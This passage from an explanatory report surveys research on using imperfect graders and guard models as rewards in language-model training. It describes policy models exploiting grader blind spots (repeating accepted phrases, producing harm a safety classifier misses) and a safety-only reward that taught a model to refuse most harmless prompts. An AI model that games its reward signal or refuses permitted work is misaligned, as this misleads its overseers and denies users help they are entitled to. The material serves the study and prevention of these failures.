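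With "python", accuracy collapsed because the model changed its whole way of answering. It wrote something that looked like Python code, followed by an invented output, rather than adding the word to a correct solution. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

These patterns also appeared in repeated runs, with two other training algorithms, and in a 32-billion-parameter model. But they depended on what the model was likely to write. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 never wrote "python" during training, so this flaw had no effect on it.

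### Why the initial error rate did not predict the outcome

The rate of random errors stays constant during training, but the rate of systematic errors can change with every update. Egashira and colleagues found that a checker with a lower miss rate at the start could lead to a less accurate model. They took the checker that accepted approximate answers and restricted it to accept errors in only one direction, either slightly too high or slightly too low. This removed some of the checker's errors and added none, yet the models, especially OLMo, ended up less accurate than with the original checker. This is probably because one-sided errors push a model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

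When a flaw was based on a word or phrase, the outcome depended on how often the model already used the phrase and how good the answers containing it were. Egashira and colleagues measured the quality of those answers with "conditional advantage", the average advantage that a perfect checker would give them. A positive value means that answers with the phrase tend to be better than the rest of their group. The researchers tried about 60 three-word phrases, each in its own training run. Four of them show the range of outcomes.

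| Phrase that the checker always accepts | Initial answers containing it | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

Rewarding the phrase "Reason step by" destroyed the model's accuracy, because the phrase comes from the prompt and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of solving the problem. Rewarding "to the result", which was about equally common, only limited accuracy. That phrase appears in normal solutions, as in "add 740.756 to the result", so the model kept solving problems while using it.

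"Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage as "reason step by" but did no visible harm. It was rarer, and the answers containing it were usually worse than average, so the reward for correct answers trained the phrase out before the model could learn to exploit it. A single error rate or a single $J$ doesn't measure a phrase's conditional advantage, its frequency, or the quality of the answers containing it.

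The harm to training also depends on how reliably a flaw works. When "python" caused a wrong acceptance only 80% of the time, training slowed greatly but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the flaw, and training went almost as well as with a perfect checker.

### Errors that nobody planted

Flaws in real graders can have the same effects. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, a language-model judge tended to accept answers that began with a stock phrase for introducing reasoning. After training, 94% of the policy model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". In another study, which used a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts on mathematics, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly because the policy model learned to submit empty answers.

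But a persistent error doesn't always spread. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) compared two test sets for the same 250 Python tasks. The original set has about three tests per task and accepts some wrong programs every time they appear. The other has about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each set, in five runs of 400 steps.

The original tests inflated the reward during training by 8.4 points, but on new tasks the model trained with them was only 0.2 points behind the other model, and the true gap is unlikely to exceed 0.75 points. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong stayed roughly constant from the start of training. The untrained model also produced these wrong programs, which suggests that training preserved existing mistakes without teaching the model to make more of them.

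This was probably because each bug fits only one task. A program that mishandles empty lists may pass the tests for one problem, but writing it again won't help with the next, whereas "Certainly" works on every problem. The errors were not simply trivial. Zhang examined all 2,821 supposedly wrong programs that had earned a reward and found that about 48% contained real bugs. The rest were mostly artifacts of the stricter tests.

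Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate, and the outcome depends on whether the policy model can find and reproduce the error. The pattern is consistent, but the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Also, no equation like Rad and colleagues' exists for errors that a policy model can exploit.

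### From arithmetic to safety

Nearly all of this evidence comes from arithmetic, mathematics and code, so developers can't use it to estimate how likely a plateau or collapse is in safety training.

In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the models had difficulty adding long decimals but could easily write "Certainly". Safety training is less vulnerable because a chat model can already refuse harmful requests, and refusing usually earns the reward, so the model has less to gain from finding a blind spot in the grader. This advantage shrinks if the reward also favors helpful answers, because a detailed harmful answer that passes the grader may then earn more than a refusal.

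Blind spots in guard models may also cause errors less consistently than the planted ones. The reassuring sentences that Lee and colleagues added to harmful answers rarely fooled Jev, and a policy model probably could not learn to exploit an effect that weak. But the researchers tested only a few kinds of sentence. A policy model in training produces tens of thousands of varied answers, and the reward reinforces any variation that gets past the classifier.

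Other differences make safety training riskier. A bug usually fits one programming task, but a disclaimer, a fictional frame or a textbook tone can accompany almost any harmful answer. In this respect, guard-model errors look more like "Certainly" than like the bugs in Zhang's experiment. A plateau is also worse in safety training, because the model keeps giving harmful answers that the grader misses, whereas in arithmetic it stops improving.

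If a model's performance on arithmetic collapses, researchers can detect it immediately by checking the answers. In safety training, the true reward is unknown, and people often disagree about difficult cases. The few experiments that used safety verdicts as rewards had to measure the remaining harm with other imperfect graders.

### A reward with the wrong sign

Rad and colleagues had to create a grader with a negative $J$ by flipping verdicts, but OpenAI once trained on an inverted reward by accident. Ziegler and colleagues, who worked there, were training GPT-2, an early language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books in a chosen style. People picked the best of four continuations, a reward model learned from their choices, and the policy model then trained on

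$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\pi$ is the policy model. The second term is the drift penalty, which kept the text close to ordinary English.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes what happened when a change to the code introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Normally this would have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The outcome suggests that the two changes left the model training on roughly

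$$-r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

so that it sought the lowest scores while still writing fluent English. The instructions had told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations. The model quickly learned to write nothing else, and OpenAI called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

Inverting a grader's verdicts turns $J$ into $-J$. The reward model here scored text on a scale instead of labeling it safe or unsafe, so the comparison is loose, but it helps explain why the result was so extreme. The reward model had learned to give low scores to the text people most disliked, and the bug trained the policy model to produce that text. If the reward model had learned nothing about explicit text, the bug would not have pushed the policy model to write it.

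The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after the run had finished. They suggested a safeguard that would let anyone labeling the outputs halt training, modeled on the cord Toyota workers can pull to stop an assembly line.

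## Turning verdicts into rewards without teaching blanket refusal

A refusal is almost always safe, so a model that refuses everything gets close to the highest reward that a safety-only grader can give. When the Qwen Team trained a small chat model on Qwen3Guard's verdicts alone, it became 100% safe by one measure but refused 96.6% of the time. Adding a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusing cut refusals to 5.3%, but a harmful answer that the grader fails to flag can then get a much higher reward than a refusal. Other reward designs handle this differently, and in several the outcome depends on the size of the reward for a good refusal.

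### Why refusing everything pays

Suppose an answer earns 1 if the grader labels it safe and 0 otherwise. With a perfect grader, a refusal and a safe, useful answer both earn 1, so the reward favors neither. If training also applies a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the original model, the best policy keeps the original ratio between the probabilities of answers that earn the same reward, so only harmful answers would become rarer.

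A grader is probably more likely to falsely flag a detailed answer about a sensitive subject than a one-line refusal, which breaks the tie in favor of refusing. If it flags 5% of useful answers and no refusals, then under the same formula the odds of refusing rise by a factor of $e^{0.05/\beta}$, which is 2.7 when $\beta$ is 0.05 and about 148 when $\beta$ is 0.01. The policy model's own mistakes also favor refusing. If one in ten of its attempts at a useful answer is harmful and the grader catches it, such attempts earn 0.9 on average, while refusals still earn 1.

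Rewards learned from people can fail in the same way. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI model that, after its first training run on human safety data, got a perfect safety score but refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation. Only a third of the harmless prompts in the data had an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model had learned to score refusals almost as highly as useful answers. The safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training set. Mu and colleagues fixed the problem by adding a poorly rated refusal to every harmless prompt.

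A simple remedy is to use a different reward on harmless prompts. Lee and colleagues did this by subtracting the probability that the answer is a refusal. The remedy requires knowing which prompts are harmless.

### The Qwen3Guard experiment

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares a safety-only reward with one that also counts helpfulness. The Qwen Team trained Qwen3-4B, a chat model that can either answer directly or write out its thinking first. The grader was the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard. For a prompt $x$, thinking $t$ and answer $y$, the guard-only reward is

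$$r(x,t,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the grader labels both } t \text{ and } y \text{ safe} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A "controversial" label counts as not safe here. The hybrid reward adds a score $w$ from WorldPM-Helpsteer2, a reward model for helpfulness:

$$r(x,t,y) = \begin{cases} \min(-10, w) & \text{if } t \text{ or } y \text{ is unsafe} \\ \min(-5, w) & \text{if } y \text{ is a refusal} \\ w & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

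The training prompts were all harmful requests, some plain and some disguised, from the public WildJailbreak collection. Qwen3-4B wrote eight answers to each, and the team dropped every prompt whose answers were all safe or all unsafe, since such prompts provide no signal. This left about 6,700 samples for direct answers and 13,700 for answers with thinking. The team trained the model with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a relative of GRPO that also compares the answers within a group.

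The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. The Qwen Team didn't let Qwen3Guard measure the results of its own training. Instead, it used two reference judges, WildGuard and the general language model Qwen3-235B. These are the results for direct answers:

| Model | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Safe, by WildGuard | Refusals | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
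| Guard-only reward | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Hybrid reward | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% |

The Qwen Team doesn't say which prompts the refusal rate covers, which matters because refusing a harmful request is often right. If it covers all 2,210, the guard-only model refused about 2,135 of them. At most 2,000 of those were harmful, so it must have refused at least about 135 of the 210 harmless prompts, or about 64%.

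But the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, which tests how well a model handles general requests, fell by only one point, and its scores on mathematics and science questions barely changed. The model seems to have learned to refuse requests that resemble its training prompts, including harmless ones, and to treat other requests much as before.

The hybrid model rarely refused, although nine in ten test prompts were harmful. Its safe responses must therefore usually have given general information or redirected the user. The results were similar with thinking switched on, when WildGuard rated 97.4% of responses safe and the model refused 6.2% of prompts. In that mode, however, its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, fell from 55.9% to 51.2%.

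### Why two judges can disagree by 12 points

On 2,000 harmful prompts, the hybrid model's safety rates would mean that Qwen3-235B labeled 270 answers unsafe and WildGuard only 38. The two judges would then have disagreed on at least 232 answers.

Qwen3-235B was already the stricter judge before training, when it classified 52.5% of answers as unsafe, compared with 35.3% for WildGuard. After training, those rates fell to 13.5% and 1.9%. The gap between the judges narrowed from 17 to about 12 percentage points, but the relative drop in unsafe answers was larger according to WildGuard (95%) than according to Qwen3-235B (74%).

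One explanation is that training mostly removed the harm that guard models detect. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, both guard models, may share blind spots, in which case WildGuard would miss much of the harm that Qwen3Guard's verdicts had rewarded. The form of an answer can also make a guard model and a general model disagree. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the general model gpt-oss-120b flagged many answers that opened with a refusal and then supplied the requested content, while Qwen3Guard labeled few of them unsafe.

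The gap could also come from a difference in standards rather than exploitation. Suppose both judges rank answers in the same order, but Qwen3-235B has a lower threshold for harm. If training makes most harmful answers milder, many will fall below WildGuard's threshold while staying above Qwen3-235B's. The hybrid reward may encourage such answers, because it rewards engaging with a harmful request as long as the grader doesn't flag the answer. It may even reward controversial answers, since it penalizes "unsafe" ones and the Qwen Team doesn't say whether that includes the controversial label, as it does for the guard-only reward.

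Qwen3-235B may also flag too many answers. Human labels on the disputed answers would help separate these explanations, but the Qwen Team reports none. The judges' near-perfect agreement on the guard-only model doesn't settle the question either, because almost all of its answers were refusals.

### What a miss earns under the hybrid reward

The hybrid formula gives a detected harmful answer at most −10 and a refusal at most −5. If the classifier misses a harmful answer that isn't a refusal, that answer gets its full helpfulness score, just as a safe, helpful answer does. The consequences described below are inferred from the formula, and the Qwen Team did not measure them.

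Suppose a group contains six refusals and two detailed harmful answers, one of which the grader misses. The helpfulness model gives each harmful answer +5 and each refusal −1. The table shows the GRPO advantages under the guard-only reward, the hybrid reward, and the hybrid reward without its refusal penalty.

| Answers | Guard-only | Hybrid without refusal penalty | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 refusals | +0.38 | +0.10 | −0.16 |
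| 1 harmful answer, missed | +0.38 | +1.68 | +2.40 |
| 1 harmful answer, caught | −2.65 | −2.27 | −1.44 |

With the guard-only reward, the missed answer gets the same reward as a refusal. Adding the helpfulness score raises the missed answer's reward above a refusal's, and the penalty for refusing widens the gap. In this group, the penalty makes the refusals' advantage negative, so training discourages the six correct refusals and strongly reinforces the missed harmful answer.

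With these scores, a harmful answer receives an average reward of $5m - 10(1-m)$, where $m$ is the grader's miss rate for that kind of answer. This exceeds the −5 for a refusal if the grader misses more than a third of such answers. Without the refusal penalty, it would have to miss more than 60%, so the penalty lowers the miss rate at which harmful answers score better than refusals.

The policy model can also give a safe answer without refusing. If this scores +1 for helpfulness, harmful answers earn more on average only when the grader misses more than 73% of them. A 10% miss rate would be low enough to prevent this if the errors were random, but not if the grader had a blind spot where it missed nearly every harmful answer. The missed answers would still earn more than the safe ones whenever the helpfulness model preferred them.

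### Rewarding the right kind of refusal

OpenAI's rule-based rewards, published in 2024, take a different approach. Instead of asking a grader whether an answer is acceptable overall, Mu and colleagues divided the question into smaller ones:

1. They wrote propositions that are either true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "states an inability to comply" and "is judgmental towards the user".
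2. A language model estimated the probability that each proposition was true.
3. Rules combined the propositions into five classes, from "ideal" to "contains disallowed content". The rules depended on whether the prompt called for a firm refusal, a sympathetic one or a full answer.
4. A linear model multiplied each probability by a weight and added the total to the score from a helpfulness reward model.

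In symbols, the total reward for an answer $c$ to a prompt $p$ is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the helpfulness score, each $\phi_i$ is one of the probabilities and $w_i$ is its weight. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights on sets of four synthetic answers whose correct ranking they knew. They used a hinge loss:

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{tot}}(\text{better})\big)$$

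The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. With so few weights, fitting takes minutes on a laptop. The researchers needed only 518 human-labeled answers, which they used to refine the grader's instructions. The grader's ability mattered a great deal, as the largest model judged 93.6% of the propositions correctly and the smallest 43.8%.

People then compared three large models without knowing which was which. The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it measures the trained model's performance rather than a classifier's.

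| Training data or reward | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless prompts not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data added | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Rule-based rewards had the best balance, although their 1.3-point lead over the helpfulness-only model is within the margin of error. The difference was much clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, where the helpfulness-only model answered safely 69% of the time and the model with rule-based rewards did so 96% of the time. Rule-based rewards greatly reduced over-refusal, but the model trained on human safety data answered these unsafe prompts safely more often, at 99.8%.

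Mu and colleagues also tried fixed weights, which make it easier to see what reward a harmful answer gets when the grader overlooks the harm. An ideal answer gets 1, an answer of the wrong type without disallowed content gets −1/3, and one with disallowed content gets −1. If a prompt calls for a firm refusal, a harmful answer that the grader thinks is harmless should still get −1/3, because it isn't a refusal. A good refusal gets 1, though the helpfulness score may narrow the gap. Under these rules, the harmful answer would match a refusal only if the grader also mistook it for one.

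A safe, partly helpful answer to the same prompt also gets −1/3, so the rules don't favor it over harm the grader misses. The reward also depends on the prompt's label. People agreed with 85% of the automatic labels that called for a full answer. If a harmful prompt gets this label, the rules penalize refusing and favor complying unless the grader notices the disallowed content.

### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

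OpenAI's later method, safe-completion training, does not require deciding in advance whether to refuse a prompt. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show why this decision is fragile in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. OpenAI's o3 answered in full when they asked for the technical details of igniting a material used in fireworks, but refused when they asked for the same details in a slightly more suspicious way.

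In their method, one reward model scores safety $s$ from 0 to 1 and another scores helpfulness $h$ from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A severe violation has $s = 0$ and receives no reward, however helpful it is, while a mild one receives part of its helpfulness score. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives. A good refusal can therefore get a high reward, but a bare "I can't help with that" gets little. Before this stage, the policy model learns from examples to choose between answering fully, giving only general guidance, and refusing with alternatives.

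Under this reward, a harmful answer that the grader misses gets its full helpfulness score, the same as an equally helpful safe answer. Suppose the harmful answer has a helpfulness of 0.9, a bare refusal 0.1 and a refusal with good alternatives 0.7. For the product and the two Qwen rewards, the table shows what share of harmful answers the grader would have to miss before harmful answers received a higher average reward than the safe options. The hybrid's scores come from the earlier example. The table assumes that the grader never flags the safe options and gives $s = 0$ to every harmful answer it catches.

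| Reward | Harm beats a bare refusal | Harm beats a safe alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, guard-only | never | never |
| Qwen, hybrid | above 33% | above 73% |
| Safety × helpfulness | above 11% | above 78% |

The exact percentages depend on the invented scores, but the product offers little protection if the policy model can only refuse bluntly. Many guard models miss more than 11% of harmful answers. The credit for indirect helpfulness and the earlier training that teaches the model to offer alternatives are therefore important to the design.

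Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions in two ways. They trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in the safety method, and they compared GPT-5, trained with safe completions, with o3, trained to refuse. The second comparison isolates the effect of the safety method less well because the two released models differ in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, 9% of them about erotic content and 10% about sensitive information.

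In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training improved safety on ambiguous requests and kept it about the same on clearly malicious ones. However, safety fell slightly on malicious requests for help with illegal acts. Among safe answers to malicious requests, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale.

Human reviewers, using their own standards instead of OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. These ratings are reassuring because a different kind of grader supplied the reward.

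The remaining violations also tended to be milder. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, a model judged 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This fits a reward that gives partial credit according to severity, though the many other differences between the two models may also have contributed.

### A graded score that follows a written policy

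In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) also multiply safety by helpfulness, but their safety score depends on a written policy. They argue that ordinary guard models make poor rewards because their probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, which hides the difference between a borderline violation and a severe one.

To get a more gradual score, the researchers wrote stricter and looser versions of the same rule. A strict rule on violence might ban all graphic scenes, while a looser one might ban only severed limbs. The model learned to give the same answer a lower safety score under the stricter rule. The researchers kept a pair of rules only if a statistical test showed that the stricter one caught nearly everything the looser one did. When two of them checked 100 pairs, the rule meant to be stricter was stricter in 85.

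On a benchmark of unusual policies, the resulting model had an F1 of 94.6, compared with 84.0 for Llama Guard 3. Its average calibration error was also lower, at 0.076 against 0.169. Jiang and colleagues then used three graders to train Mistral-7B, an open chat model, to follow policies that their reward model's training had not covered. The table shows three of these policies as examples, and each cell gives safety from 0 to 1, followed by helpfulness.

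| Policy for | Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 8B as judge | Configurable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Arab book publisher | 0.62 / 4.5 | 0.92 / 3.8 | 0.77 / 4.8 |
| A film production company | 0.78 / 4.3 | 0.87 / 3.5 | 0.81 / 4.9 |
| A public prosecutor | 0.84 / 4.5 | 0.94 / 4.1 | 0.85 / 4.9 |

The configurable model improved both scores compared with Llama Guard 3. Llama 3.1 produced models that were safer but less helpful, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to excessive refusal. The configurable model has the best combined score under every policy, but a developer who cares more about safety might prefer the Llama 3.1 result. For the book publisher, choosing the configurable model lowers the safety score from 0.92 to 0.77.

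A harmful answer that the grader misses gets the same reward here as an equally helpful safe answer, and more than a refusal with a low helpfulness score. As with any probability reward, the graded score reduces the reward for a missed answer only when the grader's confidence is low. Jiang and colleagues did not specifically test whether a policy model learns to exploit the grader's mistakes.

### Staying away from the decision line

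The designs so far try to make the policy model itself safe. Ball and Haupt (2025), in *Don't Walk the Line*, assume that a filter will block unsafe answers after training, and they train the policy model to write answers that the filter can classify easily. Their method is called Boundary Guidance. If $u$ is a helpfulness score and $t$ is the classifier's probability that the answer is unsafe, the reward is

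$$R = \begin{cases} u + t & \text{if } t \geq 0.5 \\ u - t & \text{if } t < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Among equally helpful answers, one with $t = 0.02$ earns $u - 0.02$ and one with $t = 0.45$ earns $u - 0.45$, but an obviously harmful one with $t = 0.98$ earns the most, $u + 0.98$. Ball and Haupt's theory instead gives a blocked answer $t - 1$, or −0.02 in this case, with no credit for helpfulness because nobody will see it.

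A harmful answer that the classifier misses, with $t = 0.02$, gets as much reward as an equally helpful safe answer, and more than a refusal if its helpfulness score is higher. Unlike the other rewards, this one is even higher when the classifier catches the harm, so the policy model gains nothing by disguising it. But safety then depends heavily on the filter, because anyone who ran the model without one could get answers that training had made more openly harmful.

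Ball and Haupt trained four models on 7,880 prompts, with Llama Guard 2 as the classifier. They also tried a guard-only version that leaves out $u$ and treats both ends of the scale equally. GPT-4.1 scored the answers after filtering. The table lists harmfulness from 0 to 3, then helpfulness from 1 to 4.

| Model | Before training | With helpfulness score | Guard-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 / 2.13 | 0.17 / 2.26 | 0.01 / 1.40 |
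| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 / 2.72 | 0.04 / 2.75 | 0.03 / 2.75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 / 2.63 | 0.04 / 2.66 | 0.01 / 2.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 / 2.77 | 0.03 / 2.71 | 0.05 / 2.80 |

The guard-only reward made the smallest model refuse almost everything, but the three larger models stayed as helpful as before. Rewarding safety alone can therefore cause blanket refusal, but doesn't always. The training data may partly explain why the results differed from those of the Qwen3Guard experiment, since 3,000 of Ball and Haupt's prompts were ordinary requests, while all of the Qwen Team's were harmful. A drift penalty and a single pass through the data may also have kept the larger models from learning to refuse everything.

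In another test, Ball and Haupt rewarded openly unsafe answers to unsafe prompts, on the theory that the filter would catch them. The filter blocked 305 of the 14-billion-parameter model's test answers, up from 33. Helpfulness fell, and harmfulness rose from 0.14 to 0.27 because the filter didn't catch enough of the unsafe answers.

Training also cut every answer off after 96 tokens, or roughly 70 words, so the classifier never evaluated harm that would have appeared later. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that Boundary Guidance relies on the classifier being more accurate far from its decision line. The method would therefore treat confident misses like Jev's as clearly safe.

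## Do models learn to produce the harm that the classifier misses?

Lee and colleagues trained two small chat models with safety judges and tracked how often the models produced harm that the judges missed. When the reward was a judge's probability, missed harm became rarer in all 11 runs, but in most of them it made up a larger share of the remaining harm. When they reduced the same judge's output to a yes or no, missed harm became more common, even though scores on a standard safety benchmark still improved.

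### The share of harm missed and the amount

Two rates describe what happens to missed harm. Both count confident misses, the harmful answers that a grader passes with high confidence. The gate-pass rate is confident misses as a share of the harmful answers, and the passed-harm rate is confident misses as a share of all answers to harmful prompts. Training can move them in opposite directions, as in this invented example with 1,000 answers to harmful prompts:

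| | Harmful answers | Confident misses | Gate-pass rate | Passed-harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 10 | 10% | 1.0% |
| After training: concentration | 30 | 6 | 20% | 0.6% |
| After training: escape | 60 | 18 | 30% | 1.8% |

Concentration means that harm falls but the grader misses a larger share of what remains, while escape means that the amount of missed harm grows. Total harm fell in both cases, so a developer who tracked only the total would consider both successful.

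The two rates are linked:

$$\text{passed-harm rate} = \text{harmful share of answers} \times \text{gate-pass rate}$$

Missed harm falls as long as the rate of harmful answers falls by a larger factor than the gate-pass rate rises. A rising gate-pass rate is weak evidence that the model is exploiting the grader, because training removes the harm the grader catches, so the harm it misses makes up more of what remains even without exploitation.

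### How the runs worked

Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps. At each step, the model wrote eight answers to each of 32 prompts. About 40% of the prompts were harmful, and the rest were borderline or ordinary requests. The researchers compared six rewards and ran each combination of model and reward that they tried at least twice.

| Reward | Score for an answer to a harmful prompt | Llama runs | Qwen runs |
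|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 minus Jev's probability of harm | 5 | 2 |
| Probability plus helpfulness | the same, with a helpfulness score added on other prompts | 2 | 2 |
| Yes/no | 1 if Jev's probability of harm is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Referral | Jev's probability, or gpt-4o-mini's yes/no verdict if Jev is unsure | 2 | 2 |
| General model | gpt-4o-mini's yes/no verdict | 2 | 2 |
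| WildGuard | 1 minus WildGuard's probability of harm | 2 | 0 |

The researchers measured harm with two reference judges, Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, neither of which influenced the reward. For Qwen3Guard, they counted only the "unsafe" label as harmful. They compared roughly 5,100 answers to harmful prompts from the first 50 steps with roughly 15,400 from steps 150 to 299. They called a change significant if its 95% interval excluded zero.

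The table below shows the early and late rates for the main Llama runs. Only the last column uses gpt-oss.

| Reward | Harmful answers | Gate-pass rate | Passed-harm rate | Passed-harm rate, gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, run 1 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% | 0.70% → 0.44% |
| Probability, run 2 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 12.5% → 32.1% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 1.12% → 0.72% |
| Yes/no, run 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% | 1.42% → 1.98% |
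| Yes/no, run 2 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 10.3% → 30.2% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 1.49% → 2.16% |
| WildGuard, run 1 | 8.8% → 0.4% | 3.1% → 55.2% | 0.27% → 0.21% | 0.95% → 2.01% |
| WildGuard, run 2 | 10.1% → 0.6% | 1.5% → 33.0% | 0.16% → 0.21% | 1.18% → 1.54% |

### With a probability reward, missed harm shrank

Eleven runs used Jev's probability as the reward, including those that also used the helpfulness score. Measured with Qwen3Guard, the passed-harm rate fell in all 11, and the fall was significant in seven. Measured with gpt-oss, it fell in ten and rose slightly in the other, from 0.82% to 0.94%.

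Concentration varied a lot between runs that differed only in their random seed. In run 1, confident misses fell by 64% and all other harmful answers by 72%, so training reduced both at nearly the same rate. In run 2, confident misses fell by only 25% and the others by 78%. Most settings had only two seeds, which is too few to tell which result is typical.

Raising the learning rate did not lead the model to produce more of the harm that the classifier misses. In one extra Llama run with 2.5 times the learning rate, the gate-pass rate rose from 17.7% to 31.2%, but passed harm still fell from 1.91% to 0.77%. In two runs with a lower learning rate and a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, passed harm fell less, to 1.04% and 1.09%. All these runs lasted 300 steps, and the model saw each prompt at most once, so much longer training could produce different results.

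The absolute levels are probably overestimates, because the human audit of the two gentler runs found few of the suspected misses harmful. This doesn't undermine the downward trend unless the share of suspected misses that were actually harmless changed during training. The audit couldn't test for such a change because it covered only the last 50 steps.

### With a yes/no reward, it grew

Under the yes/no reward, Llama's passed-harm rate rose by 1.5 percentage points in one run and 1.7 in the other. Both increases were significant using Qwen3Guard's labels, and gpt-oss's labels also showed increases, of about 0.6 points each. In the second run, total harm fell by more than a third. Harm that Jev flagged or scored as uncertain halved, but harm that it passed with high confidence nearly doubled.

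A benchmark would not have revealed this. On HarmBench, the share of harmful requests that Llama carried out fell from 28.7% before training to 16.3% and 16.7% after. Lee and colleagues point out that a developer who relied on benchmarks would have accepted this reward.

It is less clear that the yes/no form caused the rise in passed harm. Passed harm also rose on Llama when gpt-4o-mini supplied some or all of the verdicts, but none of those increases was significant. On Qwen, it fell slightly in all four such runs, and the researchers never tried Jev's yes/no verdicts on that model. They also used only one cutoff, 0.5. A stricter cutoff would have denied a reward to many doubtful answers that this one treated as perfectly safe. The human audit didn't cover the yes/no runs, so nobody knows how many of the extra misses people would call harmful.

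### Why the form of the reward might matter

Lee and colleagues suggest that yes/no rewards provide too few signals and that each signal is too large. Under the yes/no reward, 92% of Llama's groups for harmful prompts gave no signal because all eight answers in the group earned the same reward, compared with 70% to 75% under the probability reward. A yes/no run therefore learned from only about 300 groups for harmful prompts, while a probability run learned from around 1,000.

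So many uniform groups imply that harm came in blocks. Chen and colleagues give the chance that a group of $G$ answers contains both safe and unsafe ones, if each answer is safe with probability $p$:

$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

If 17% of answers were harmful and spread evenly over the prompts, 77% of the groups would be mixed. Even if Jev flagged only half of those harmful answers, about half of the groups would still be mixed, but only 8% were. Llama must have given much the same kind of answer each time it saw a particular prompt, so training had few chances to contrast a harmful answer with a refusal.

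The size of the signals is a weaker explanation. Early in training, the standard deviation in groups with differing rewards was about 0.41 under the yes/no reward and 0.06 under the probability reward. But these runs used GRPO's default of dividing by the standard deviation, which puts the advantages on the same scale.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation may instead explain how a probability reward can discourage answers that the judge gets wrong. Suppose a group has seven refusals that each earn 0.98 and one harmful answer that the judge confidently misses, which earns 0.95. A yes/no reward would give all eight a 1, so the group would provide no training signal. Under the probability reward, the 0.03 gap is the only difference in the group, and the division scales it up. The refusals get an advantage of +0.38 and the missed answer gets −2.65, the same as if the judge had caught it.

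That gap would hardly matter in a group that also contained caught answers, but caught answers become rare as training succeeds, so small differences would decide more and more groups. The effect requires the judge to be at least slightly less sure about a harmful answer than about a refusal. This account follows from the formula, but the experiment did not test it directly.

A shortage of signals can't fully explain escape either, though it may make escape more likely. On Qwen, 85% to 86% of groups gave no signal when gpt-4o-mini supplied yes/no verdicts, compared with 40% under the probability reward, but passed harm still fell slightly.

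### Health prompts and the rest

After training, Lee and colleagues sorted the prompts by subject and found that the rise in passed harm on Llama was significant only for medical and mental-health prompts. With Jev's yes/no reward, passed harm rose by 5.2 and 6.7 points on these prompts, compared with 1.1 and 1.2 points on all others. The same pattern appeared in the four Llama runs that used gpt-4o-mini's verdicts.

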